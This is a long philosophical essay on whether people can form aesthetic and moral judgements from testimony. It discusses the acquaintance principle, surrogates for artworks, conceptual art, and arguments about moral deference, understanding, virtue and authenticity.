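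Livingston (2003) proposes the usual amendment in *On an apparent truism in aesthetics*, which requires experience either of the object or of an adequate surrogate for it. Livingston, as quoted by Sauchelli, defines a surrogate as adequate if it shares enough of the original's relevant aesthetic features or, where it depicts the original, if enough of those features can be observed in it. A good recording of a concert and a good translation of a novel both qualify, but a film of the novel probably does not.

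How much a reproduction must preserve depends on the work and on the judgement being made. Hopkins remarks that reproductions preserve the blandness of Edward Hopper's paintings perfectly but lose much of Cézanne's intensity. Marcel Duchamp wrote "L.H.O.O.Q. Shaved" under an unaltered copy of the *Mona Lisa*, as a joke about an earlier copy on which he had drawn a moustache. *Conceptual Art* (Hanson 2011) gives the card's size as 21 by 13.8 centimetres, against 77 by 53 for the original. Someone who had seen only Duchamp's card could say something about the calm of the sitter's face, but would be wrong to call Leonardo's painting witty.

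Besides likeness, a surrogate needs either a connection with the original, such as a camera provides, or a judge who knows that the two match. Two pebbles on different beaches may look exactly alike by chance. As Sauchelli explains Livingston's point, someone who has seen only one of them cannot safely judge the other by it, because either could have been different without affecting the other. But if she has held both, noticed the match and then lost one, she can use the remaining pebble to remind herself how the lost one looked.

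### Scores and memories

A conductor reads the score of a symphony she has never heard and decides that the slow movement is beautiful. Her verdict seems legitimate if she can hear the music in her head. Tooming (2026), in *Layered Imaginative Acquaintance*, counts this as surrogate experience, a permissible but non-standard way of becoming acquainted with music written for performance. Hopkins also accepts imagination, because people rely on it whenever they decide which clothes go together or how to decorate a room. He therefore allows for pictures and imagining in his own version of the principle, which requires the judge to grasp from experience that her belief is true. He used to think that people could also savour beauty by imagining it, but he now doubts this because the pleasure may be only part of what they imagine.

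Tooming thinks imagination is a poor substitute for experiencing some works because the person imagining is always in control. Mark Rothko wanted viewers to stand close to his large fields of colour and let the feelings come. Someone who only imagines one of these paintings can change it at will, so it cannot surprise her in the same way. Christo and Jeanne-Claude's *The Gates* (2005) consisted of 7,503 gates along 23 miles of paths in Central Park, and visitors were supposed to walk through them. A conductor reading a score is better placed, because the notes specify what she should imagine.

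Memory raises a different difficulty. Suppose a woman saw a film at twenty and found it beautiful, but at fifty cannot recall a single scene. Most people would still let her say that it was beautiful. The original principle allows this, since she has seen the film, but Hopkins's version needs a further clause for verdicts that someone reached through experience and has kept. The clause is reasonable, but it leaves her in much the same position as someone who relies on testimony. She no longer has the grounds for her verdict, and she trusts it because she trusts the person who reached it. If she now thinks she had poor taste at twenty, she should doubt the verdict, just as she would doubt one from a friend with poor taste. A defender of the principle can say that the verdict is at least her own, but that doesn't make it better supported.

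### Inferring that something is beautiful

The principle is meant to exclude inference, but Hopkins admits that it cannot exclude every inference. Someone who has seen that one vase is elegant, and knows that another is its perfect double, can infer that the other is elegant too. This inference works for qualities that depend only on appearance, and the principle can easily accommodate it by treating the first vase as a surrogate for the second.

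Induction from an artist's other works is harder to accommodate. Sauchelli suggests that Titian's *Diana and Actaeon* gives a reasonably good sense of how Titian balances the figures in *Diana and Callisto*, where twisting bodies again stretch across the canvas. Someone who has seen the first painting has had a partial surrogate for the second. But if she has admired twenty Titians and knows only that another exists, she has strong evidence that it is good and very little idea of how it is good. Like the person who has only heard about *Timbuktu*, she can say that it must be wonderful, but it seems hasty to say flatly that it is. If the principle is about knowledge, her case is a problem for it, because a long and consistent record can give people knowledge of other things. Her inference may well fall short of knowledge, since great painters sometimes paint badly, but that is an ordinary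 weakness of induction and has nothing to do with beauty.

When a painting is lost and only ancient praise of it survives, a judge's verdict on it rests on testimony, as it does with the eighteenth-century singer. The principle can allow such a verdict only by ceasing to apply. Hopkins points out that there may be other evidence. One might infer that Helen of Troy was beautiful from the passions she aroused. This inference relies on what she led people to do and feel, not on what they said about her, so it is not testimony. It also does not apply a rule of taste, which would link beauty to Helen's other qualities. Similarly, if travellers crossed the sea to look at a statue, that is evidence of its beauty, whatever they wrote about it afterwards. But a principle that allows such evidence no longer requires judges to respond to the object themselves.

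*Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* describes a more extreme case. A machine creates an exact copy of a film critic, Quaid, on Mars while he stays on Earth. The copy visits the volcano Olympus Mons, finds it beautiful and reports this to Earth. The Quaid on Earth seems entitled to believe him, since he would have reacted the same way, though he still understands the volcano's beauty less well than his copy does. It is hard to see why a perfect double can stand in for a vase but not for the person judging it. Real friends are only roughly alike, so the case supports relying on a like-minded friend only to the extent that the two are alike and the hearer knows it.

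### Art that nobody needs to see

In 1917 Duchamp submitted a urinal titled *Fountain* to an exhibition of the Society of Independent Artists, and the organisers rejected it in breach of their own stated principles. Anyone who has read that sentence seems able to judge that *Fountain* was witty and impudent. Noël Carroll, whom Hanson quotes, suspects that many people who have made insightful remarks about it have never seen it.

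Konigsberg (2012), in *The Acquaintance Principle, Aesthetic Autonomy, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, adds examples of conceptual art, in which the idea matters more than the look. In 1953 Robert Rauschenberg asked the painter Willem de Kooning for a drawing and spent about a month erasing it. Searching the result, *Erased de Kooning Drawing*, for visually interesting smudges misses the point of the work. Walter De Maria's *Vertical Earth Kilometer* is a brass rod a kilometre long, sunk into the ground in Kassel so that only its tip shows. Konigsberg concludes that a description of such works can give people the aesthetic experience itself, as well as the knowledge that they have certain qualities.

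One way to protect the principle is to deny that wit and impudence are aesthetic qualities. James Shelley, in *The Problem of Non-Perceptual Art* (2003), presents the issue as three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

1. Artworks necessarily have aesthetic properties that matter to their appreciation.
2. Aesthetic properties depend at least partly on what people perceive with the five senses.
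3. People can appreciate some artworks without perceiving them with the five senses.

Many philosophers had come to reject the first claim and treat conceptual art as art without aesthetic properties. Shelley rejects the second. He argues that *Fountain*'s daring, like the grace of a painting, bears on how good the work is and depends on the work's other features, and that people enjoy it for its own sake. In his view, aesthetic properties are perceptual only in the sense that they have to strike us and we cannot infer them. Someone who laughs on reading about *Fountain* has then met the requirement, at least in spirit.

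Another defence treats the description as a surrogate for the work. If *Fountain* is an idea, then an accurate statement of that idea acquaints the reader with the work. According to Sauchelli, Louise Hanson argues against both parts of this defence. If the work were an idea, it would survive the destruction of the object, which she finds counterintuitive. There would also be no reason to treat the object differently from a photograph of it. She also argues that surrogates work by perceptual likeness, and that a description does not look or sound like what it describes.

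Sauchelli replies that the original urinal has disappeared and that Duchamp replaced it without creating a new work. Sauchelli adds that an English translation of *Death in Venice* can stand in for the German text although it sounds quite different. This example shows that a surrogate need not look or sound like the original. But a translation and its original are both texts, and Sauchelli claims only that descriptions can be surrogates for works that are at least partly linguistic. It is doubtful that Duchamp's urinal is even partly linguistic.

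Abell (2026), in *Art and Aesthetic Appreciation by Description*, better explains why the description works. A good description of *Fountain* gives the facts that make the work witty: the object was a urinal, Duchamp submitted it as art, and the organisers broke their own rules to keep it out. Stating the work's message instead would fall flat, as explaining a joke does. Abell calls such facts the direct determinants of a work's aesthetic properties. To appreciate a work, a person must be consciously aware of them and respond to them without having to infer what response is appropriate, but it doesn't matter how she became aware of them. Reading about the urinal may even be more useful than looking at it, since nobody can see that the organisers rejected it.

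The principle must therefore stop requiring perception for works like these, though their number is open to dispute. George Dickie asked why people should not also appreciate *Fountain*'s gleaming white surface and pleasing oval shape. If these features matter, a bare description gives only partial appreciation. Dominic Lopes suggests in *Conceptual Art Is Not What It Seems* that conceptual art only appears to be visual art and is really a new art form. If so, someone who admires the urinal's curves may be judging it as the wrong kind of thing.

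Mathematical proofs involve even less perception. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. Any prime that divides this number must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list contains all the primes. A reader who has followed this argument has experienced the proof and can judge for herself whether it is beautiful. She has no original to visit, because a full enough description of a proof is the proof. The principle can allow her verdict if "experience" includes thinking something through. Hutcheson already understood beauty this way when he wrote of an internal sense that theorems can please. Someone who hears that a proof is beautiful but cannot follow it is still relying on testimony.

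### A painting in words

Abell doubts that any description would let a reader appreciate Artemisia Gentileschi's seventeenth-century painting *Judith Slaying Holofernes*. Suppose a woman looking at the painting describes it in a series of letters to a man who has never seen it.

In her first letter she says only that the painting is powerful. This is testimony, and it leaves him with nothing of the painting to respond to. She then writes that it shows two women holding a man down on a bed while one of them cuts through his neck with a sword. The subject helps make the painting horrifying, and he may feel some of that horror as he reads. But the same description would fit thousands of possible paintings, many of them bad.

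Next she describes the arrangement. The women's forearms and the man's raised arm meet around his head, strong light picks them out against a dark background, and blood runs down the white sheets. Her reader can now roughly picture the scene and see why it might be powerful, but he has to invent much of it, and the letter would fit a clumsy copy as well as the original.

So she sends the angle of each arm, the width of the blade and the name of every colour. A single sentence can convey some appearances exactly, such as Abell's examples of a perfectly spherical sculpture and, for a reader who knows the colour, a canvas painted uniformly in International Klein Blue. But words convey complicated shapes and exact shades poorly, and her measurements bring the man no closer to seeing the expression on Judith's face.

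Finally she divides the canvas into a hundred million points and sends him the colour of each one and the thickness of the paint. Hopkins notes Sibley's worry that descriptions are always too general to capture the details on which aesthetic qualities depend. This description is detailed enough, but reading one point a second without sleeping would take the man more than three years, and he would still have no idea what the painting looked like. He could give the numbers to a printer and get an excellent surrogate, but it would be a picture rather than a description.

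Whether any of these letters is an adequate surrogate for the painting depends on what "adequate" means. If it means leading to the right verdict, the first letter is adequate as long as the woman is a good judge, and the principle then permits the testimony it was meant to exclude. If it means containing all the information that fixes the painting's visible qualities, the last letter is adequate, although nobody could judge the painting by reading it.

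Abell's account suggests a more useful meaning, on which a description is adequate for a particular reader if it makes him aware of the features that the work's aesthetic qualities depend on, so that he can respond to them. Adequacy then comes in degrees. The letters about the subject and the arrangement allow some appreciation, but none of the letters allows an ordinary reader full appreciation. A reader with a vastly better memory and visual imagination might get it from the hundred million points, so Abell treats the need to see such a painting as a contingent fact about human languages and minds. Even the reader with these abilities would have to trust the woman about the facts. If she had made up the blood, his horror would not be a response to Gentileschi's painting. But he would be relying on ordinary factual testimony, which pessimists about beauty accept.

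### Is the amended principle trivial?

Malcolm Budd gave up the principle as a claim about knowledge. In a passage that Konigsberg quotes, he wrote that there is "no insurmountable barrier" to passing on the knowledge that something is beautiful. A person can learn from someone else that a line is graceful, but she can appreciate its gracefulness only by perceiving it in the line. Livingston proposed two replacements for the principle. One says that human descriptions happen to be inadequate for some qualities of extraordinary works, such as Schubert's music. The other says that even a perfect description does not allow a person to gauge what the experience of a work is worth, and may spoil the experience. For example, a review can truthfully report that a film has a surprising ending, but a reader who learns the ending from it can no longer find out how good the surprise is.

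Sauchelli tries to save a principle about judgement by requiring experience of the quality instead of the object. To judge that something is elegant, a person must have experienced elegance somewhere, or an adequate surrogate for it. This is close to Budd's point about the green door, and the condition is very easy to meet, because anyone who has seen other beautiful films meets it. Sauchelli adds that the experience must be as specific as the judgement, so judging that the film is beautiful in its particular way would still require something close to seeing it.

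On Tooming's view, artists and artistic traditions set the rules for engaging with each work. Acquaintance is whatever experience those rules treat as standard, and a surrogate is whatever they permit as second best. Tooming accepts the charge that this makes the notion of acquaintance "somewhat trivial" and counts that as an advantage, since paintings, scores and installations call for different kinds of experience. But the rules of a practice cannot settle what people are able to know. If a sculptor forbade anyone to judge one of her sculptures from photographs, a good photograph could still show that it was graceful.

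The amended principle has some content as long as "adequate" does not just mean "good enough for the verdict". On Abell's account, for example, it implies that nobody needs to look at *Fountain* and that a single view of a sculpture is not enough. But these are claims about appreciation, and both sides already agree that testimony alone cannot supply that. As a claim about knowledge, the principle has to allow perfect doubles, long records and like-minded judges. The notion of an adequate surrogate does not explain why the principle should then exclude a reliable friend's testimony.

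## Moral testimony and what the person who defers lacks

Wollheim thought that moral judgements, unlike aesthetic ones, did not need first-hand experience. Many later philosophers have found a problem with second-hand moral judgements too, though they usually cannot put it down to the hearer not having seen something. Their standard example comes from Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always loved meat but has lately begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. She does not think them through. A friend she knows to be honest and usually right tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

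Nobody would have objected if Eleanor had taken her friend's word about a train time. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, describes a man on his way to a boxing match who meets a friend. She tells him which street the stadium is on, and he sets off towards it. She then tells him that watching boxing is morally wrong, so he turns round and goes back to his hotel. It is normal for him to follow her directions but strange for him to give up the match just because she says it is wrong. Sarah McGrath treats it as a datum that pure moral deference seems more problematic than deference on many other subjects, and thinks a theory of morality should explain why.

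Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, claims only that moral deference has some fault that other deference generally lacks, so that it would have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring. The risk of acting wrongly might outweigh this fault almost every time. Howell accepts that small children must defer to become moral agents at all, and that sociopaths often should defer.

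Many apparent examples of pure deference are not pure deference. In one of Philip Nickel's cases, a friend who is addicted to heroin and alcohol asks a man for rent money, and the man's mother advises him not to lend it until the friend gets his life together. Fletcher finds nothing odd about taking her advice. The son knows that he and his mother care about the same things, so he can treat her verdict as evidence that the loan would help the friend avoid facing his addiction. In McGrath's death penalty example, by contrast, someone who has all the relevant facts and has thought carefully about them finds the death penalty permissible, or remains undecided. He then judges it impermissible solely because another person, who knows no more facts than he does, says so.

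Howell ranks cases of deference by how troubling they are. Relying on a scientist about how much animals suffer is harmless. Asking a priest who shares your values whether to put honesty or respect first when your parents ask if they brought you up well is slightly troubling. Taking a basic value from the priest that is new to you is the most troubling. Howell also thinks that people can defer improperly to themselves. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should believe it. But if he has forgotten his values and discovers that he used to think abortion wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that view again for that reason alone.

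### Does Eleanor gain knowledge?

If there are no moral facts, or nobody can know them, Eleanor's friend has no knowledge to give her. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, makes two replies. First, testimony might still pass on true or better justified beliefs, so the sceptic would also have to deny that moral beliefs can be true or justified. Second, anyone persuaded by such sweeping scepticism ought to stop making moral judgements, but people who hesitate to defer still make them and think they should make up their own minds.

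Another suggestion is that moral knowledge is a kind of know-how, which, like knowing how to swim, is hard to pass on by telling. Some moral knowledge surely is know-how, since being kind without being patronising takes practice. But Hills points out that people also know *that* they should be kind rather than patronising, and it is unclear why they could not learn this from someone else.

A more promising explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. Nobody accredits them, and McGrath argues that we cannot test them as we test other experts. Anyone can check a weather forecast by waiting for the weather, but we can check someone's answers to hard moral questions only by doing the moral reasoning ourselves. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) replies that if this is a reason to distrust Eleanor's friend, it is equally a reason for Eleanor to distrust herself, since she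 has no independent check on her own judgement either. People also trust each other's eyesight and arithmetic, although they can test them only by more looking and more arithmetic. Howell adds that we can confirm an adviser's record on questions we are able to judge and then defer to her on others. Eleanor also needs her friend to be right only about this question.

Disagreement causes more trouble for Eleanor. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a supposed Monet who finds that distinguished experts disagree about whether it is genuine. The owner cannot settle the matter by taking one expert's word. Many thoughtful and generally reliable people think that eating meat is permissible, and Eleanor would now think so too if she had happened to ask one of them. So she may well not know that eating meat is wrong, even if it is. This makes her a poor test case, because her deference would be just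 as faulty on a disputed question about art history.

Disagreement cannot be the whole explanation, however. Howell points out that almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture people for fun, yet deferring to someone on that question seems worse than deferring on a controversial one. Sliwa explains such cases differently. Suppose Sam sees a child drowning in a lake. He thinks it would be good to save her, but it would ruin his expensive suit, so he phones a friend to ask what he should do. According to Sliwa, we are disturbed that he needs to ask. Given his ignorance, phoning a reliable friend is the best thing he can do. Ignorance of plain facts can be just as disturbing, as when a sexist student surrounded by clever women has to ask a friend whether women are less intelligent than men.

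Sliwa therefore has one explanation for disputed questions and another for obvious ones. Howell tries to rule out both with a thought experiment about an app called Google Morals, which gives the correct answer to any moral question. Suppose that a user knows the app is reliable, and that his question is hard enough for a decent person to be unsure of the answer. Howell still thinks a person who simply looks it up lacks something. Not everyone shares this reaction, but neither unreliability nor shameful ignorance can explain it.

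Several philosophers defend the view that moral testimony can give knowledge. McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, argues that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they pass on justification for belief. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, also holds that people can gain moral knowledge from testimony, even if there is some truth in the worry about deference. The arguments against this view look weak, because most would either undermine first-hand moral judgement too or apply equally to disputed questions of ordinary fact.

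### A puzzle for moral realism

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts which do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. McGrath uses the contrast between moral and ordinary deference to put pressure on this view. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If realism is true, many moral facts are neither trivial nor impossible to discover, so some people will know more of them than others do.
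2. Where some people know more than others, we expect deference to them to be straightforward, as it is in geography or science.
3. Pure moral deference does not seem straightforward.
4. So morality differs from what realism would lead us to expect.

McGrath claims only that this casts "prima facie doubt" on realism, meaning doubt that a good enough explanation could remove. The realist's rivals do not have an easy explanation either. Crude expressivism would leave Eleanor nothing to learn, but Sliwa objects that it cannot make sense of moral disagreement. More refined versions, such as Gibbard's, can make sense of disagreement but no longer offer the easy explanation, as was also the case with beauty. A simple subjectivist, who thinks that what is wrong for each person depends on that person's own attitudes, can explain why Eleanor should not trust her friend, but must accept that moral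 truth is relative to each individual.

Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, raises a related puzzle about whether moral judgements are beliefs. Beliefs should respond to evidence, including a reliable person's word. If moral judgements should not respond to such testimony, perhaps they are not beliefs. Hills suggests that they are beliefs in a broad sense, since they represent the world and can be true or false, but that they aim at understanding instead of knowledge. She calls these states "uliefs". On this view, Eleanor could gain an ordinary belief that eating meat is wrong and still lack the ulief that a mature moral judgement should be. Gorodeisky and Marcus similarly separated aesthetic judgement from the belief that a film is good. Hills's proposal lets a realist keep the moral facts and still expect deference to seem odd, but only if something about understanding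 makes it the proper aim of moral judgement.

### Moral understanding

Someone who understands why an act is wrong grasps the reasons that make it wrong, and Hills explains this grasp as a set of abilities. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that eating meat is wrong because farming makes animals suffer. If Eleanor understood this, she would believe both that it is wrong and that the suffering is the reason, and in suitable circumstances she could do six things:

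1. follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the facts about suffering that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong;
4. draw a similar conclusion about a similar case, for example from the way hens live to whether she should buy eggs;
5. give the right reason when told that eating meat is wrong;
6. give the right reason when told the answer in a similar case, for example that buying fur is wrong.

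Her friend's bare verdict gives her few, if any, of these abilities. Howell imagines a user who asks the Google Morals app whether it is wrong to cause pain to animals that cannot reason, and gets the answer yes. If he is then asked about animals that have no conception of themselves, he may not see that the two questions are connected.

Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly and partly because it gives actions moral worth. An action has moral worth when someone does the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right. He means well, but he is not responding to whatever makes honest dealing right, so Hills thinks his action is right but lacks moral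 worth.

Howell questions this last step. Two children learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, and the priest is only her source for that belief. This is a fair objection to the view that everyone who defers acts out of obedience. Hills can answer that Sally still does not know what is wrong with lying. If moral worth requires acting for the reasons that make an act right, such as respect for the person she is talking to, then Sally only partly meets the requirement.

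Another objection is that people can pass on reasons as well as verdicts. Sliwa points out that if you tell someone her plan is wrong because it is cruel, she can learn both that it is wrong and why. Hills thinks that knowing why falls short of understanding, because a person can memorise a reason without being able to apply it elsewhere. Howell doubts that the gap is large, since anyone who really knows why something is wrong would normally be able to explain it and recognise similar cases. Sliwa later argued, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. Hills's best reply is that the label matters less than how people acquire the abilities, which usually takes practice.

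Howell also doubts that these abilities are what deferrers lack, and he argues this with several invented characters. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. He asks Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, and from the answers he can work out and defend a verdict on anything. Ursula has no theories and cannot follow a sophisticated ethical argument or explain her own actions well, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. By Hills's list, Urkel understands a great deal and Ursula rather little, yet Urkel seems to have the deferrer's defect, while there is much to admire in Ursula. Alastair has strong intuitions and a carefully reasoned view that contains a subtle mistake. He lacks understanding, since nobody can understand why a false claim is true, but he does not seem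 to share the deferrer's defect.

Hills could say that Urkel does not understand his starting points, though Howell answers that people who rely on intuition may be no better at explaining theirs. The comparison with Ursula is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that people want more from someone's moral judgement than the ability to give explanations, which philosophers naturally prize.

Fletcher adds that concern for understanding cannot explain why pure moral deference is so rare. "It's on 21st Street. Ruth told me" is a normal reply to a question about a stadium, but "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke. Wanting their actions to have moral worth is rarely why people avoid saying such things. Fletcher finds the same oddity where moral worth is not at stake. It is sensible to ask a doctor how to become healthier, but odd to believe, on the doctor's word alone, that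 better health would be worth giving up some athletic success.

In *Moral Testimony*, Daniel Groll and Jason Decker accept that when moral deference is objectionable, it is because the person who defers lacks understanding. But they deny that this makes moral testimony different in principle from other testimony. One of Howell's examples supports their view. A theoretical physicist who asks a colleague how many dimensions string theory requires, and simply accepts the answer, falls short as a physicist even if he now knows it. Perhaps everyone is expected to understand morality as physicists are expected to understand physics. Howell objects that a physicist who doubts his own competence can resign and then defer as much as he likes, but nobody can resign from being a moral agent. He thinks the comparison therefore leaves unexplained why there should be no division of labour in morality.

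Deferring without understanding may be wrong or merely less than ideal. In 2009 Hills took the stricter view, calling it "unacceptable" for mature adults who can think about moral questions to refuse to do so. Her 2013 survey is more lenient. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who lacks temperance and tries to copy her may fail, and might do better not to start. Likewise, some people should practise making moral judgements, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, grants that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding but denies that people would understand more by ignoring it. This seems right, because Eleanor can accept her friend's verdict today and work out the reasons tomorrow, while ignoring her friend would leave her with neither.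 Deferring does harm only if it stops her thinking, which depends on her.

### Virtue, feeling and authenticity

Howell thinks the trouble with moral deference lies in the deferrer's character. A generous woman gives readily, is glad to do so and sees without being told when someone needs help. Suppose instead that a man gives a lot of money to the needy because he has learned from someone he trusts that this is right. He does nothing wrong and may even know that he is doing right. But his action reflects a wish to get morality right and a knack for finding good advisers rather than generosity.

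As Hills summarises the view, virtue requires feelings, motives, intuitions and beliefs to fit together. Deference may be a symptom that they do not, since the man might not have needed to ask if he had had the right feelings. It may also leave him with a belief that does not move him to act, or that is unconnected to his other beliefs. The view explains why Ursula seems better off than Urkel. It also explains Howell's scale, because a basic value adopted from a priest is less connected to a person's character than a priest's advice on how to apply values the person already has.

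Hills objects that people who judge for themselves can have the same lack of integration. Someone may just see that stem cell research is acceptable without relating this to anything else he believes, or see that the needy deserve help but not care much. Trusting a reliable person might also be the first step towards a well-integrated character. Howell can accept most of this because he does not say that people should refuse to defer. He argues that the person who defers lacks something, and he leaves open that deferring is exactly what that person should do, given the lack.

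Fletcher focuses on feelings such as anger, guilt and resentment. These respond to what a person seems to have done, and people who feel them think they are deserved. They are harder to change than beliefs. Suppose a friend says "my cousin did something immoral" and someone interrupts before she can go on. You may believe her, but it is hard to resent the cousin without knowing what the cousin did. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs, and some hold that moral judgements are feelings of this kind. Fletcher argues that non-cognitivists can therefore explain why pure moral deference is difficult, or even impossible, without denying that there is moral knowledge.

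Fletcher intends his own explanation to be compatible with realism and to cover aesthetic deference too. A realist can say that moral judgements are beliefs but that people expect certain feelings to accompany them. Someone who says on Ruth's word that boxing is wrong then sounds half-hearted, like someone who calls a film beautiful although it did not move him. The explanation fits this example well, but it fits less well where people judge for themselves without much feeling, as they may when deciding whether a small tax change is fair. And if the fault is a lack of feeling, Eleanor can often correct it, for example by visiting a slaughterhouse, which might move her even if her friend's verdict does not.

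Andreas Mogensen proposes that moral deference is troubling because it conflicts with authenticity, the ideal of living by values that are truly one's own. Moral convictions seem more central to who a person is than beliefs about trains. If Eleanor gives up meat because of a conviction borrowed from a friend, her life expresses the friend's values more than her own. This explains why it is less troubling to consult a priest who applies your own values than to take new ones from him. The explanation fits less well with Howell's example of the man who has forgotten his values. The view that abortion is wrong was once his own, so readopting it might seem to restore his authentic self, yet doing so still seems odd. A defender could answer that a value is his only if he endorses it now.

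It is also unclear how much authenticity matters. Most people first learned their values from parents and teachers, and gradually made them their own by living by them. A value that Eleanor takes from her friend could become hers in the same way. And someone whose authentic values are cruel would do better to borrow kinder ones. At most, then, the ideal of authenticity is one consideration to weigh against deference. Covaci (2019) similarly treats deference on moral, aesthetic and prudential questions as bad in one respect that other considerations can outweigh.

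### When people should take someone's word

Most of the examples so far are rather strange, and Sliwa thinks this has misled philosophers. She begins with ordinary advice. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are wealthier, to pay more than Sara's. Anna, a journalist about to leave for a conflict zone, does not know whether evading her family's questions would amount to lying. Susan's friends keep playing pranks on a new girl in her class, and Susan cannot tell whether this is teasing or bullying. They all ask a friend with good judgement and accept the answer. They may know all the relevant facts, including how everyone will feel, and still be unsure about the moral question.

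Sliwa gives two reasons for trusting someone else's judgement in such cases. The first is that our own may be biased. Tom and Sara will have to pay for whatever their parents do not, and Susan wants to think well of her friends. The second is that some people are better at recognising unfairness or cruelty, as an experienced doctor is better at telling signs of disease on an X-ray from harmless blotches. Relying on such a person may also teach us to recognise unfairness or cruelty ourselves.

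Hills distinguishes this kind of advice from testimony. A person who takes advice examines it and decides for herself whether to accept it, while a person who trusts testimony simply believes what she is told. Sliwa replies that careful hearers examine ordinary testimony too. If a normally reliable doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient should think before taking it. And in some moral cases the hearer should avoid further thought. If Tom and Sara keep deliberating after their friend has told them that asking for the money would be unfair, they may talk themselves back into it.

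Karen Jones had already described such a case in 1999. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism but is not good at recognising them. He notices blatant examples and can sometimes see subtler ones once someone explains them, but he cannot extend what he learns to new cases. The women in his household say that some of the men who want to join it are sexist. Peter often cannot see why, even when they tell him what they have noticed. Jones argues that he should have been willing to take their word for it. If he waited until he understood, he would in effect be using his own poor ability to recognise sexism as the test of whether it is present.

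The case is convincing, but its scope is limited. Peter already believes that sexism is wrong and needs help only in recognising it. The word "sexist" also describes behaviour while condemning it, and Jones and Schroeter observe in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* (2014) that accepting on someone's word that an act is "wrong because unjust" seems less suspect than accepting merely that it is wrong. So a pessimist can agree about Peter and still object to someone who adopts a new basic value on another person's word. Sliwa doubts there is a sharp line between learning to apply a norm and coming to accept it. The more Peter learns about what counts as sexist, the more his idea of what is wrong with it is likely to change.

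David Enoch defends deference by considering the people a mistake would harm. In *A defense of moral deference* (2014), he starts from the principle that, other things being equal, people are morally obliged to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. He concludes that deferring to a moral expert can be permissible, admirable or required.

Suppose that Susan, who has to decide whether the new girl is being bullied, judges such cases correctly seven times in ten, and that her adviser does so nine times in ten. If Susan gets it wrong, she either abandons the girl or gets her friends into trouble for nothing. Over 100 such cases, she would act wrongly 30 times if she followed her own judgement and 10 times if she followed her adviser's. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 34 of these cases, and the adviser will be right in 27 of those, or about 79 per cent. If Susan still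 follows her own judgement, for the sake of her understanding or authenticity, other people bear the extra risk.

The argument is less decisive for Eleanor. If eating meat is wrong, she does wrong by eating it, but she wrongs nobody by giving it up. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that eating meat is wrong, and a friend who is right nine times in ten tells her that it is fine. The chance falls to about 5 per cent, but giving up meat would still carry no risk of wrongdoing. She would therefore minimise the risk by giving it up whatever her friend said, though the burden on her might mean that other things are not equal. Enoch's argument supports deference most strongly when every option might wrong someone, as in Susan's case.

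His conclusion is also mainly about action. Howell distinguishes deferring in action from deferring in belief, as when a man wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming any opinion about how it looks. Susan could similarly step in because her adviser thinks she should, without deciding for herself whether it is bullying. But if she accepts that her adviser is probably right, it would be strange for her not to believe that it is probably bullying.

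A pessimist might reply that Susan's action would have less moral worth than if she had seen for herself what to do. Sliwa answers that seeking reliable advice in order to do right is itself a worthy action, and that someone who refused advice to preserve the moral worth of her own action would deserve more blame than someone who merely failed to ask. She compares an adviser to a strong swimmer. A poor swimmer who sees a child drowning should call for the strong one, and it would be absurd for her to worry about how much credit she gets.

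Someone who defers to another person on a moral decision may still be responsible for it. Harman holds that a false moral belief does not excuse wrongdoing. If she is right, and Susan leaves the girl to be bullied because her adviser wrongly said that it was only teasing, the advice does not excuse her. Harman acknowledges a tension between this claim and her view that moral testimony can give knowledge. It is hard to say both that Susan was entitled to trust her adviser and that she is to blame for doing so.

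### Passing on understanding

*Moral testimony* (Hills 2019) distinguishes two methods of teaching. In transmission, the learner accepts what the teacher says and gains second-hand knowledge. Propagation gives the learner first-hand knowledge. A mathematics teacher transmits a theorem by announcing it, and propagates it by taking the class through the proof until they see why it holds. Eleanor's friend could use propagation too, by describing how farmers raise animals, asking Eleanor whether she would treat a dog that way, and letting her answer. If Eleanor concludes that eating meat is wrong, her belief no longer depends on her friend's verdict, although it still depends on her friend's account of the facts.

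The distinction helps explain why moral advice so often comes with reasons and comparisons, which let the hearer reach the conclusion herself. But being told things may also contribute to understanding. Sliwa points out that physicists gain much of theirs with the help of textbooks and lectures. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to a speaker from cooperating with her, and argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding. In practice, moral teaching mixes instructions with reasons. A child who accepts that she must not tease her brother, and hears each time how he feels about it, may at first obey but later understand why teasing him is wrong.

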